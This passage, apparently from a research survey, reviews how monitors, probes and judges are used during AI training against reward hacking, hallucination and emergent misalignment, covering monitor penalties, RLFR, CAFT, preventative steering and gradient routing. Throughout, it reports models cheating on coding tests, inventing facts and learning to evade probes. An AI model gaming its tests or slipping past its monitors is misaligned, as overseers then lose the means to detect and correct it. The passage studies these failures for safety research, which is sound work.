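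The same researchers got a different result when they repeated the work with ten runs per condition. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that most runs still ended in cheating with either a straightforward probe penalty or a penalty from a language-model judge. Simulated monitors with 70 or 90 per cent accuracy did as well as the real monitors or better, even where the real ones had been more accurate before training. A policy can learn which kinds of answer a real detector tends to miss repeatedly, but the simulated monitors' random errors have no pattern to learn.

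The result probably changed largely because the probes were trained on different data. In 2025 the researchers trained their probe on examples of cheating from closely related loopholes, including the one under study. In 2026 they trained their standard probe on other datasets. When they instead trained one on cheating from the first three unmonitored runs, it suppressed cheating both in repeats of those runs and in seven new ones. They ran this test on an easier set of problems, which discourages cheating by itself, so it doesn't fully confirm the earlier finding. It does suggest that a probe can work well against a cheat that the developer already has examples of, but then the developer can often close the loophole instead.

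Wong and colleagues also checked whether the probe failed because the answers had changed or because the activations had, by giving the same text to the trained and original models and comparing the probe's scores. Early in training, the policy moved towards cheating that the probe would have missed even in the original model, as in the worked example. Once cheating had become common, the activations changed too, and the same text scored lower in the trained model than in the original. Indirect pressure can therefore eventually change the activations, which earlier work had not found for an ordinary reward penalty. Studies of evasion, such as *RL-Obfuscation*, had already reported that policies can learn to evade a probe when it supplies most of the reward.

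The activations sometimes changed even where the penalty succeeded. In the seven new runs, cheating stayed suppressed, but the scores of the probe trained on this particular cheat fell by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores didn't fall at all in repeats of the runs that had supplied the probe's training data. A developer can therefore remove the fault and still damage the detector, so good behaviour after training doesn't prove that the detector still works.

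Some evidence also supports the commenter who expected the damage to spread. In three runs trained against one language-model judge, that judge's accuracy dropped by 43 per cent. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training dropped by 30 to 34 per cent. These judges read text, so the result doesn't show that damage would spread between probes in the same way. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that stronger judges or better prompts might have done better.

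### How large the penalty is

A penalty can also fail with no concealment at all. The run in *Steering RL Training* that went wrong under the 90 per cent monitor is an example. Properly formatted code earned 0.5 and passing the tests earned another 3. The penalty of 3 cancelled the reward for passing, but the monitor missed one cheating answer in ten. Cheating was therefore worth

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

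on average, while an honest answer that failed the tests earned 0.5. The monitor remained accurate throughout the run, and cheating spread because it still paid better than failing honestly. With a penalty of 4, the average would have been −0.1. The researchers expected that to prevent the failure, but they warned that honest answers flagged by mistake would suffer more as well.

Larger penalties reduce cheating in other experiments. *Countdown-Code* (2026) applied flat penalties to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to cheat from examples before reinforcement learning began. Increasing the penalty lowered the cheating rate from 38 to 15 per cent on one separate set of programming problems and from 14 to 3 per cent on another. The penalties also preserved the model's performance on the original task, unlike two of the other remedies in the study.

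In the worked example, a larger λ is always better as long as the probe flags subtle cheating more often than honest work. Wong and colleagues found a limit to this when they tried penalties of half, once and twice the reward for a correct solution. At the low end, the policy learned to cheat despite the penalty, without first learning to evade the monitor. Stronger penalties suppressed cheating more effectively, but as the penalty's share of the reward grew, the probe's readings of unchanged text tended to fall further, though the correlation was weak. When the penalty was twice the reward and rose in proportion to the probe's score, 40 per cent of runs collapsed into producing only incorrect answers. The larger the penalty, the more the policy can gain simply by lowering the probe's score, whether or not it solves the problem.

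Discarding flagged answers, which both studies call screening, is gentler than penalising them. A flagged answer then has no effect on the update, so training neither reinforces nor discourages the cheating that the monitor catches. In the 2026 study, screening with a probe completely prevented the shift in the activations, but some runs still learned forms of cheating that the probe had missed from the start. Screening with a language-model judge didn't help.

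In the 2025 study, penalties suppressed cheating better than screening did. Across all the monitors, cheating exceeded 20 per cent in four screening runs and in one penalty run. Even with a perfect monitor, screening let through a small amount of cheating (0.9 per cent), because attempts to replace the tests kept increasing in cases where the code was correct anyway. A developer who wants to keep a probe usable may therefore have to accept weaker control over the fault.

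### How far the policy may move

Cundy and Gleave found that the KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. When the detector caught about 68 per cent of lies, models trained with β below 0.05 told undetected lies about 90 per cent of the time, and lying fell towards zero as β increased. When the detector caught about 91 per cent, β made much less difference. A stronger KL penalty can also compensate for a poor detector in the worked example, because it multiplies the starting shares by less extreme factors.

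The protection a KL penalty gives depends on the starting model. If that model already cheats subtly in half of its answers, a strong penalty will tend to preserve that behaviour. Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend keeping the policy close to a reference model that the developer trusts to be honest. They started with a chat model that its makers had already trained for honesty, and they caution that another kind of model might give different results.

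Staying close to the starting model also limits what a policy can learn. *Countdown-Code* does not address this, but *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) measured the effect in a coding task where unrestricted training led to cheating in 49.8 per cent of answers under one of its prompts. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the cheating, but it also kept accuracy within three points of the untrained model, so most of the benefit of training was lost. Cundy and Gleave's experiment could not detect such a loss, because their model could find every true answer in its prompt and, as they acknowledge, their dataset has no measure of task success.

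This condition is therefore hardest to meet where reinforcement learning is most useful, in teaching a model new abilities. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the penalties they used are practical for the most advanced models, because developers of reasoning models have been setting β lower and lower.

### Whether honest work pays

A developer can also raise the average reward for honest work by giving the model tasks that it can often complete honestly. If honest work in the worked example earned 0.8 instead of 0.6, the final share of honest work at λ = 1 and β = 0.05 would rise from 18 to about 92 per cent, with the same probe and penalty.

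The programming experiments show why problem difficulty matters. Under the 90 per cent monitor, cheating earned an average reward of 0.8. Wong and colleagues estimate that attempts to solve the problem earned about 1.25 on average by the time cheating usually emerged, when around 35 per cent of attempts succeeded. Honest work was therefore better rewarded on average. But GRPO compares answers to the same problem, and when the model cannot solve a problem, every honest answer gets 0.5. The occasional cheating answer that escapes the monitor then gets the highest reward in its group.

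To test the effect of difficulty, the researchers made three training sets of equal size, on which the untrained model succeeded 20, 38 and 49 per cent of the time. Without any monitor, all runs on the hardest set ended in cheating, compared with 60 per cent on the easiest. When cheating appeared on the easiest set, it came about 70 steps later on average. To check whether easier problems only delayed cheating, they doubled the length of those runs, but little changed. Easier problems also reduced cheating when a probe or a judge was in use. The benefit is limited, because a developer who wants a model to learn hard tasks eventually has to train it on them.

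Wong and colleagues then combined several of these measures and tried them on two other tasks. In one, the model answered patients' medical questions, each of which ended by suggesting a diagnosis. Half of the suggestions were wrong, and the reward gave partial credit for agreeing with them. A simple probe penalty did not reduce this agreement. Together, a more sensitive threshold, easier questions and screening instead of a penalty reduced it to the level of a model trained without the misleading suggestions, but slightly lowered accuracy. With a judge instead of a probe, a lower threshold, easier questions and a more capable judge achieved the same reduction without lowering accuracy.

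In the other task, the model wrote short biographies of historical figures. The reward depended on the number of facts as well as their accuracy, and the model learned to invent facts. An improved judge stopped this completely, but the improved probe reduced it only slightly. In this task, the easier examples and the screening made the probe's results a little worse. The probe had detected 68 per cent of the bad responses in its training data, but it detected only about 30 per cent of those that appeared once the model was regularly inventing facts.

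## What happened when probe scores were used as the reward?

Wong and colleagues had little success using a probe to stop a model from inventing facts in biographies. In February 2026, Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire reported a much better result on a similar problem. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter chat model from Google, to deal with its own hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. They call the method Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR) because the main part of the reward comes from probes that read features in the model's activations.

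Hallucinations reportedly fell by 58 per cent. Most of that reduction depends on running probes while the model answers and using their results to correct the text. Without the probes and corrections, the trained model makes 10 per cent fewer false claims than before training.

In RLFR, two probes flag a suspicious claim in the model's answer, the model responds to the flag, and another probe scores the response to set the reward. Training therefore teaches the model to handle flagged claims, and any improvement in its first drafts is a side effect, because answers aren't rewarded for having few false claims.

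### Labels from Gemini, probes on Gemma

The study uses LongFact++, a set of questions on subjects such as medicine, law and biography that call for long, factual answers. Gemma answered each of about 21,000 questions four times. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another Google model, then picked out every checkable claim, such as a name, a date or a citation, and looked it up on the web. It checked each claim twice, and Prasad and colleagues kept the verdict only if both checks agreed. Of about 5 million claims, 65 per cent were supported, 23 per cent were unsupported, and the rest were undecided. An average answer contained about 65 claims, 15 of them unsupported. The study counts unsupported claims as hallucinations.

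Next, Prasad and colleagues had Gemma respond to each of its 1.1 million unsupported claims. The prompt presented the claim as a student's work that a grader had flagged. Gemma could maintain the claim, retract it by admitting that it was unsure, or correct it by giving the right fact. It maintained 39 per cent of the claims, tried to correct 48 per cent and retracted 13 per cent. Gemini graded the attempts, again using web search. Only 15 per cent of the corrections fixed the error without adding a new one, while 69 per cent of the retractions withdrew the right thing.

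With these labels, Prasad and colleagues trained four probes on Gemma's activations:

| Probe | What it predicts | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Whether a token belongs to the same claim as the token before it | Monitoring |
| Classification | Whether a claim is a hallucination | Monitoring |
| Correction | Whether Gemini would accept a correction | Reward |
| Retraction | Whether Gemini would accept a retraction | Reward |

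Some accounts merge the two purposes. *Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of Goodfire, describes a single probe that both guides the model while it answers and provides the reward. The separation matters to the dispute because training never rewards the model for a low score from the monitoring probes.

All four probes are more complex than a weighted sum of activations. The localisation probe is a small four-layer network of the same general type as a language model. The other three use attention, which lets a probe give some tokens in a passage more weight than others. All four are still far smaller than a conventional reward model, and Prasad and colleagues argue that this leaves them fewer ways to fit the labels while learning the wrong thing. Given one hallucinated claim and one supported claim, both kept out of its training,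 the classification probe ranks them correctly 94 per cent of the time.

Gemma's activations contain information about errors that Gemma goes on to make. In the company's summary of the study, Prasad and colleagues offer some possible reasons why it still makes them. The model may not be confident that a task calls for facts, since people also ask it for fiction. Its earlier training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers. Or the mechanisms that check facts inside the network may be too weakly connected to those that write the sentence.

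Gemma's activations were more informative than its written ratings. Prasad and colleagues drew 256 responses to each flagged claim from the untrained model, then chose one using either the reward probes or Gemma's own written ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. A single response drawn without selection dealt properly with the claim 17 per cent of the time. Choosing by Gemma's ratings raised this to 22 per cent, and choosing by the probes raised it to 34 per cent. In an earlier version of the project, a model trained with the written ratings as its reward hallucinated more than before, but the researchers found the experiment too expensive to repeat with the final method.

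### One claim, from flag to reward

In one answer, the trained model called Babe Ruth a "12-time World Series champion (some as a player, some as a coach)". The localisation probe marks where such a claim begins and ends, and the classification probe estimates the chance that it is false. If the estimate reaches 0.7, the model receives the claim in a separate prompt and has to maintain, retract or correct it. Here the model corrected the claim to seven titles, all as a player, and Gemini accepted the correction.

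During training, the model writes 32 responses to each flagged claim. Suppose that the reward probe would give every response to the claim about Ruth a score of 0.9. The rewards would still differ:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Says that Ruth won seven titles, all as a player | 0.9 |
| Corrects the claim, but with less specific information than the original | 0.65 |
| Says that the model is unsure of the number and withdraws it | At most 0.59 |
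| Stands by the twelve titles | 0 |
| Is too vague, or mentions the "student" or the "grader" | 0 |
| Is unreadable or too long | −0.2 |

The update compares each response's reward with the average for its group of 32. Prasad and colleagues ran 360 updates, each on 32,768 responses.

They describe the reward as a product of legibility, substance and the probe's score. Substance means that the response stays on topic and says specifically what was wrong. A copy of the original Gemma reads the text and judges its legibility and substance. The probes can't judge these qualities because they were trained only to predict whether a response resolves a claim, with no penalty for bad writing. Because the three parts are multiplied, a failure on legibility or substance cancels the probe's score, whereas in a sum a high enough probe score could make up for an unreadable response.

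Retractions have a lower maximum reward than corrections because they are easier to learn. The model only has to identify the doubtful claim and express uncertainty, so it could learn to retract everything. Prasad and colleagues also added a penalty that grew when retractions exceeded 40 per cent of the usable responses. Their full results suggest that the penalty was necessary. After 60 updates, the model correctly retracted 50 per cent of the caught hallucinations and fixed only 3 per cent. By the end, it correctly retracted 36 per cent and fixed 17 per cent. The total had hardly changed, but more of the successes gave the reader the right fact.

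### What the frozen copy prevents

During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes each response the policy has written, so the reward is not computed from the policy's own activations.

This rules out one way a detector can fail. Under RLFR, the reward depends only on the text the policy writes, so the shift in activations that Wong and colleagues observed would not raise the reward.

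The frozen copy doesn't stop training from rewarding bad corrections that the probe overrates. Prasad and colleagues print an example of a failed correction that scored 0.785. The checks for legibility and substance rule out some bad responses whatever their score, and a KL penalty with a weight of 0.02 keeps the policy from moving too quickly. But every 192 updates, the researchers replaced the reference model for this penalty with the current policy. In the last part of training, the penalty therefore measured distance from a partly trained model and protected less against gradual drift from the original.

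Prasad and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the experiment, that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations". The set-up can't really establish this, because the policy could increase the reward only by changing what it wrote. Comparing the two would require a reward that the policy could also increase by changing its representations. The result supports using a frozen copy as a precaution, but it doesn't show what the same model would have done without one.

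### Where the 58 per cent comes from

Prasad and colleagues tested the trained model on 999 new questions, with Gemini again identifying the false claims. The averages below come from their full results for three random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run:

| Stage | False claims per answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Gemma by itself | 17.5 | |
| Trained model by itself | 15.8 | 10% |
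| Trained model with its responses inserted in the answer | 9.6 | 45% |
| The same, after allowing for what the responses put right or spoil | 7.4 | 58% |

The first 10 points came from the model making fewer mistakes in its first drafts. This was a side effect of training on flagged claims, since nothing rewarded the model for writing better drafts. After 60 updates, the model had learned to retract claims, but its first drafts still contained as many false ones as the untrained model's. Most of the improvement came between then and update 300.

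Placing the responses in the text accounts for another 35 points. When the monitor flags a claim, the system adds the model's correction or retraction straight after it. The model continues writing from there and makes fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. The correction may stop the model from building on an earlier error, and may also make it more careful in general. Prasad and colleagues suspect the second effect but haven't established how it works.

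The last 13 points come from the responses themselves. Of the 9.6 false claims left in an average answer, the monitor catches about 5.4. The model fixes 22 per cent of those and properly retracts 36 per cent, which removes about 3.1 false claims. But the monitor also flags about 0.9 true claims per answer, and the trained model withdraws or "corrects" nearly all of them. The net gain is 2.2 claims per answer.

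The 58 per cent reduction counts a false claim as removed if the model later corrects or withdraws it, even though the false sentence stays in the text. The answer about Babe Ruth, for example, still contains the claim of twelve titles, followed by "actually, let me check that" and the correct number. In the original sentences alone, the reduction is 45 per cent.

Training also caused the loss of true claims. Before training, Gemma maintained 29 to 44 per cent of the true claims that the monitor wrongly flagged, depending on the seed. Afterwards it maintained almost none. The reward explains this well enough, since the model got nothing for maintaining a claim. The prompt still offered that option, but the model had in effect learned to treat the monitor's flags as correct. In one answer, it explained contract law with a made-up example about a sculptor called Moreau who refuses to finish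 a statue. After a flag, it objected that no sculptor of that name had created such a statue.

Prasad and colleagues also used best-of-32 sampling for the final figures. The model writes 32 responses to a flagged claim, each of which retracts, corrects or maintains it. The answer uses whichever response of the most common type has the highest probe score. The extra sampling adds little, as the system reaches about 57 per cent with a single response.

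Much of the reduction doesn't require reinforcement learning at all. Untrained Gemma, with the same monitor and with its own responses inserted in the text, makes about 31 per cent fewer hallucinations:

| System | Better first drafts | Effect on later text | Claims put right, net | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, responses inserted | 0 | 26 | 5 | 31% |
| Trained model, responses kept separate | 10 | 0 | 21 | 31% |
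| Trained model, responses inserted | 10 | 35 | 12 | 57% |
| Trained model, responses inserted, best of 32 | 10 | 35 | 13 | 58% |

The fairest estimate of training's effect is the difference between the untrained and trained systems, about 26 points with a single response each. A simpler method can produce part of that gain. Prasad and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma directly on the data they had collected for the reward probes, and the number of training steps implies that they used only the successful corrections and retractions. With the monitor and inserted responses, this model reached 39 per cent, although its first drafts didn't improve. They evaluated it on only one seed, but if the result holds, training with the probe reward gained about 17 points more than copying good examples.

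### Side effects and cost

The drop in false claims did not come mainly from the model claiming less. Its ordinary answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average after training, compared with 63.6 before. With responses inserted, the average fell to 59.1, a 7 per cent drop that is much too small to account for the 45 per cent drop in false claims. Training also doesn't seem to have made the writing noticeably worse. When Gemini compared answers from the two models without inserted responses, it preferred the trained model's in 508 cases and the original's in 491.

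Inserted responses can still ruin an answer. In about 3 per cent of cases, the model wrongly denied something essential to the question and couldn't recover. Asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, it first corrected a detail and later wrote that it knew of no such case. It then alternated between discussing the case and retracting what it had said. Prasad and colleagues expect a more capable model, trained with the responses in place, to avoid this.

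The researchers also ran ten standard benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics. Nine scores changed by at most one percentage point, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Goodfire describes this as no degradation. The comparison would be more convincing if the tests had worked better on the original model. On the MATH benchmark, for example, that model scored 23 per cent in their tests, whereas Google reports 84 per cent. The researchers suggest that differences in prompting and answer extraction may explain the gap. Both models took the same tests, but a test that greatly understates a model's ability may also fail to detect a decline in it.

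The case for using probes as rewards is largely that they cost less. Over the first 300 updates, the reward system took 12.43 hours on 128 graphics processors at $2.40 an hour each, or about $3,800. Using Gemini to grade the 32,768 responses in each update would have cost about $344,000, some 90 times as much. For Gemini, Prasad and colleagues counted only a web search fee of $35 per thousand requests.

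This comparison leaves out the cost of labeling training data for the two reward probes. Gemini graded about 660,000 corrections and retractions for this purpose, which would cost about $23,000 at the same price. With that included, the probes are about 13 times cheaper for a first training run. The advantage grows if a developer reuses the probes, as long as they still work.

### Whether the probes still worked

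Prasad and colleagues tested the reward probes on responses from the trained model. The model wrote 32 responses to each flagged claim, and the probes chose among them twice, once using the frozen copy's activations and once using the trained model's own. Gemini graded the chosen responses. The study's text describes a test on one seed, but the full results list three. On average, the chosen response dealt properly with the claim 55.5 per cent of the time with the frozen copy's activations and 55.3 per cent with the trained model's.

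This means a developer can discard the frozen copy after training and halve the memory needed. But it is weaker evidence than it seems that the probes still work on the trained model's activations. A single response from the trained model already succeeds 52 per cent of the time, and choosing among 32 adds only about 3 points, so a useless probe would probably have lowered the result by no more than that. Before training, the same selection added 14 points, from 17 to 31 per cent. The gain could have shrunk without any damage to the probe, because a policy that mostly writes responses the probe rates highly leaves little to choose between.

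The test also compares two readings of the same probe. If the trained model has learned to write a kind of bad correction that the probe scores too highly, both readings may be wrong in the same way and still agree. Gemini's grades are better evidence here because they don't depend on the probe's score. They rose during training, so the policy was improving at the task as graded by Gemini, not only getting higher probe scores.

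Gemini isn't fully independent, though. It also supplied the labels for the probes, using the same prompts and search tools, so a consistent mistake could pass into the probe, then the policy, then the evaluation. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that the shared procedure makes most labels consistent by design. To check for errors, they reviewed more than 500 random examples by hand, repeating the web searches themselves.

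The monitoring probes also still detected false claims after training. On the trained model's own activations, with responses kept separate from the text, 88 per cent of the claims they flagged were false (their precision), and they found 61 per cent of all false claims (their recall), compared with 62 per cent before training. When the responses were inserted into the text, precision was 85 per cent and recall was 56 per cent, compared with a recall of 62 per cent for the untrained model in the same arrangement. Recall may have been lower because the inserted responses prevent errors that are easy to detect and leave the harder ones, or because the probes are less accurate on the altered text.

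These figures show that reinforcement learning with one set of probes can leave another set intact, which was not obvious beforehand. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep using a monitor after training, but this monitor was not one that training optimized against. The classification probe selected the claims the model had to respond to, but its score never entered the reward.

### How far the result carries

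RLFR gave the policy less reason to keep hallucinating than the programming experiments gave models to keep cheating. A coding model that cheats can earn the full reward for a problem it can't solve. In RLFR, a hallucination earned nothing, and the policy could always admit uncertainty instead, for a reward of up to about 0.6. In Wong and colleagues' biography task, the reward also depended on the number of facts, so inventing a fact could increase it. That difference may explain much of the contrast between the two results, although the studies also used different probes and training procedures.

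Good labels also exist for this fault. Gemini can look up how many titles Babe Ruth won, but there is no such way to check whether a model gave a correct answer for the wrong reasons. RLFR's success is therefore weak evidence about probes that have to learn from staged examples.

Prasad and colleagues call the survival of the probes "only a first data point". They write that the desired behaviour was easier to learn than evasion of the probe in their case, but that more optimisation might plausibly change this. In OpenAI's experiment, the penalty helped for about a quarter of the run before concealed cheating spread, so Prasad and colleagues' 360 successful updates on one 12-billion-parameter model do not settle whether the probes would survive longer training.

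No independent group appears to have repeated the study, and its authors work for Goodfire, which sells the approach. *Understand and debug your AI model*, a page for Goodfire's commercial platform Silico, credits the 58 per cent to using interpretability in training, but the same probes achieve about 31 per cent on an untrained model.

A Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), had a very different outcome. The students trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic puzzles whose solutions a program can check. A linear probe on the trained model's activations identified correct solutions almost perfectly, but when they put the same probe into the reward, the model's performance collapsed. The model is much smaller than the one in RLFR, and the task has an exact check that makes a probe unnecessary, so this isn't a failed replication.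 But the probe was more accurate than any of Goodfire's, so a probe's accuracy before training can't be what made RLFR work.

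## Can a model's internals shape training without serving as a reward?

In the experiments so far, a detector's score counted towards the reward or the loss, so a model could do better in training by changing that score. A few methods avoid this by suppressing a concept inside the model while it trains, supplying the concept from outside, or confining it to parameters that the developer later deletes. The developer still has to intervene inside the model, but no answer gets a higher reward because a detector missed it.

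Researchers have mostly tested these methods in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce example texts and there is no reward. They usually try to prevent emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, a model may praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to unrelated questions. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. A model can apparently learn both to write insecure code and to play a malicious character from such examples, and researchers aim to teach it only the first.

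### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues, including Nanda, introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. It has three steps:

1. Find candidate directions in the model's activations. One version uses principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.
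2. Have a person interpret the directions and pick those that correspond to the unwanted concept.
3. Fine-tune the model while removing those directions from its activations every time it processes a text.

For a direction v of length 1, the removal replaces the activations h with

h − (v · h)v

Later layers then receive the same input regardless of the size of h's component along v. Training can't reduce the loss by strengthening the concept along v, and there is no score to lower either.

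*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a 32-billion-parameter coding model. After ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code, 4.0 per cent of the model's coherent answers to general questions were misaligned. CAFT reduced this to 0.5 per cent with principal components and 2.4 per cent with a sparse autoencoder. The model also learned its task of writing insecure code less well, doing so in 85 and 87 per cent of new cases, compared with 94 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning.

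*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) says CAFT achieved a roughly tenfold reduction on two models, but objects that each new model needs its own sparse autoencoder and a person to interpret the features. In the figures above, only the principal-component version comes near that. That version needs no sparse autoencoder, though someone still has to interpret the directions.

Nadaf's own experiment shows a larger benefit and a larger drawback. He compared a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's activations on identical text, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one. He extracted a small set of directions from the differences and removed them from the activations while fine-tuning the model on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions left them at 27.5 per cent. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was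 being trained on. Nadaf notes that he measured both outcomes on the same scale of alignment, so the second result partly follows from the first. Still, the experiment doesn't establish that removing a concept can prevent the misaligned answers without also preventing the bad advice.

There appears to be no published test of CAFT in reinforcement learning, and its success with fixed training examples may not carry over. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own training examples, so any misconduct that remains despite the intervention can be rewarded and become more common in later examples.

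### Preventative steering

A persona vector is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with whatever they say). According to Lambert, software can extract one automatically from a written description of the trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues, in 2025 research with Anthropic, used these vectors for preventative steering, which adds the vector for an unwanted trait to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards.

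Suppose that a model fits its training texts best when its activations lie 3 units along the vector for sycophancy, and that they start at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the parameters until the activations reach 3. If the developer adds 3 units during training, the model already fits the texts in this respect, so the parameters don't have to change. When the developer removes the addition after training, the activations return to 0. Subtracting 2 units during training would have the opposite effect, because the parameters would have to supply 5 units for the activations to reach 3, and all 5 would remain afterwards.

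Real networks are more complicated, but one result fits this picture. Nadaf reports an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a model away from a harmful persona during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24 to 51 per cent, though they ran each condition only once.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested the method on three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on sycophantic or hallucinated answers raised the measured trait from 4–34 per cent to 89–100 per cent. With the strongest steering they tried, sycophancy still reached 28, 60 and 76 per cent on the three models, and hallucination reached 70, 77 and 95 per cent. Scores on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, hardly changed.

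The steering also changed behaviour it was not aimed at. Steering against hallucination made all three models comply with far fewer harmful requests on HarmBench, a standard test. On one model, compliance fell from 72 to 4 per cent. This may be partly because the hallucination data had itself weakened the models' refusals. Steering against sycophancy had small effects in both directions, and on a Llama model it raised compliance from 8 to 12 per cent. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once, so the small differences may be noise.

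At least one paper has tested preventative steering in reinforcement learning. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on the number puzzles from *Countdown-Code*, where a model submits both a solution and the code that tests it. They calculated a steering vector from the average difference between the activations of cheating and honest answers, and added it during training. The resulting model cheated less than one trained without intervention, but it still cheated.

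### Gradient routing

Both CAFT and preventative steering need a direction for the unwanted concept. Gradient routing needs only labels for some of the training data, and it controls where in the network the model stores what it learns. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. The model processes every example in the usual way, but when training calculates the update, a mask blocks it from reaching chosen parts of the network. In the simplest case,

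change to region r = −η × m × gradient for region r

where η is the size of the training step and m is 1 if the example may update that region and 0 if it may not. A developer can route labelled bad examples to one region and delete it after training.

Cloud and colleagues argue that routing can work better than throwing away the bad examples when the labels are incomplete, because of an effect they call absorption. Once a region has learned features from the labelled examples, those features also help the model predict related unlabelled examples, so the model has less need to learn the same thing elsewhere. In one test, they routed 20 word tokens connected with virology to a small part of a 700-million-parameter model. They deleted that part, repaired the general damage with a little ordinary training and then retrained the model briefly on two virology texts. The model's prediction error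 on virology was still 0.17 higher than before, even when the 20 tokens were left out of the measurement, while its error on ordinary text was only 0.03 higher.

Cloud and colleagues also ran a very small reinforcement learning experiment. A policy moved around a five-by-five grid containing a diamond it was supposed to reach and a ghost it was supposed to avoid. The training system could tell the two apart only in some episodes, and the policy could observe which squares the system could check. With an ordinary reward, the policy learned to avoid the ghost when the system could check and to head for nearby ghosts when it couldn't. Cloud and colleagues instead routed the checked episodes to one of two modules, depending on whether the policy had reached the diamond or the ghost, and afterwards used only the diamond module. With checks on 5 per cent of squares, this policy did about as well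 as ordinary methods with checks on six times as many squares.

Later work applied gradient routing to larger models, but mainly outside reinforcement learning. Ward and colleagues brought it to reinforcement learning of language models in October 2026. Their method, GRAFT, freezes the model and trains two added sets of parameters, called "retain" and "forget". When a monitor flags an answer as cheating, the update reaches only the forget set, at double strength. Unflagged answers update both sets. The researchers also train the retain set by itself on programming problems that offer no opportunity to cheat, so that the model still works after they delete the forget set.

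In the number puzzles, the researchers designed the monitor to catch every case of one kind of cheating and none of the others. When they penalised flagged answers, the model stopped using that kind and cheated in other ways on about 26 per cent of answers. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. With GRAFT, the model cheated openly on up to 38 per cent of answers during training. After the researchers deleted the forget set, cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero, and on a version of the puzzles that ruled out cheating, the model solved about 16 percentage points more than it had before training. When they trained both sets on every answer and then deleted one, the model still cheated on about 22 per cent of answers, so the routing made a difference.

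The monitor's verdict never lowered the reward for a puzzle answer, so training did not reward the policy for avoiding a flag. But under GRAFT, a cheating answer that the monitor misses still earns full reward and updates the retain set, the parameters that the developer keeps. Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why this did little harm. A model that already cheats openly gains little from finding other ways to cheat. The forget set may already make undetected cheating likely, which leaves less for the retain set to learn. Or most of the learning from missed answers may happen in the forget set. The first reason fits the puzzle experiment, where new kinds of cheating did not emerge, but the evidence for the other two is weak.

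GRAFT also failed in some settings because the model came to produce only cheating answers, which left no honest ones to reinforce, and it often did worse than a penalty at the intended task. Ward and colleagues chose problems on which penalties were known to fail, and used simple monitors with fixed blind spots. In six further small test problems, they also penalised flagged answers during part of the training, so those results are weaker evidence that routing alone works. All the monitors judged what the model wrote. A probe could flag answers instead, but they did not test one.

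### Intentional design

In February 2026 Tom McGrath, a co-founder of Goodfire, proposed a more ambitious use of interpretability in the company's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Normally, a model in training learns either everything an example teaches or nothing from it. McGrath wants developers to split each update into parts with readable labels and choose which parts the model learns. He calls this programme intentional design.

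His example is a text in which a model does basic mathematics while talking like a pirate. A model that trains on many such texts gets better at mathematics and also learns to talk like a pirate all the time. To see this in advance, one calculates the gradient with respect to the activations at each token and compares it with the features of a sparse autoencoder. For feature k, the calculation is

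score of k = average over tokens of a × (d · g)

where a is the feature's strength at that token, d is its direction and g is the gradient. The features come with labels that software has written, so the result is a list of concepts that the update would affect. For the pirate text, the list includes the expected ones, but also encouraging language and transitional phrases beginning with "So". A person could then ask the model to stop talking like a pirate, and the training system would discard the matching parts of the update. McGrath also imagines a language model that does the selecting for every example, guided by a written constitution.

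He concedes that this is a toy problem with easier solutions, such as training on pairs of answers with and without the pirate-speak. The essay doesn't reveal the selection algorithm or give any results for it. It presents RLFR as an early product of the approach, but RLFR uses probes to calculate a reward and doesn't choose between parts of an update.

The obvious algorithm would subtract the pirate direction from each gradient. McGrath says this fails because it works against gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts parameters to reduce the loss. Every text in the data is in pirate-speak, so learning to predict pirate-speak lowers the loss. If the developer blocks one direction, training still favours any other change that produces the same words.

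Gilligan-Lee and colleagues observed something similar with insecure code. They calculated a direction from labelled examples of aligned and misaligned answers, then removed it from the gradient throughout fine-tuning. They also tried a method of their own, GRASP, which needs no labels. GRASP first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and finds the dominant pattern in how each weight matrix changed. It then discards that model and repeats the training without letting updates follow those patterns. An epoch is one pass through the data:

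| Training | Misaligned answers | Insecure code, as trained |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 4.0% | 93.9% |
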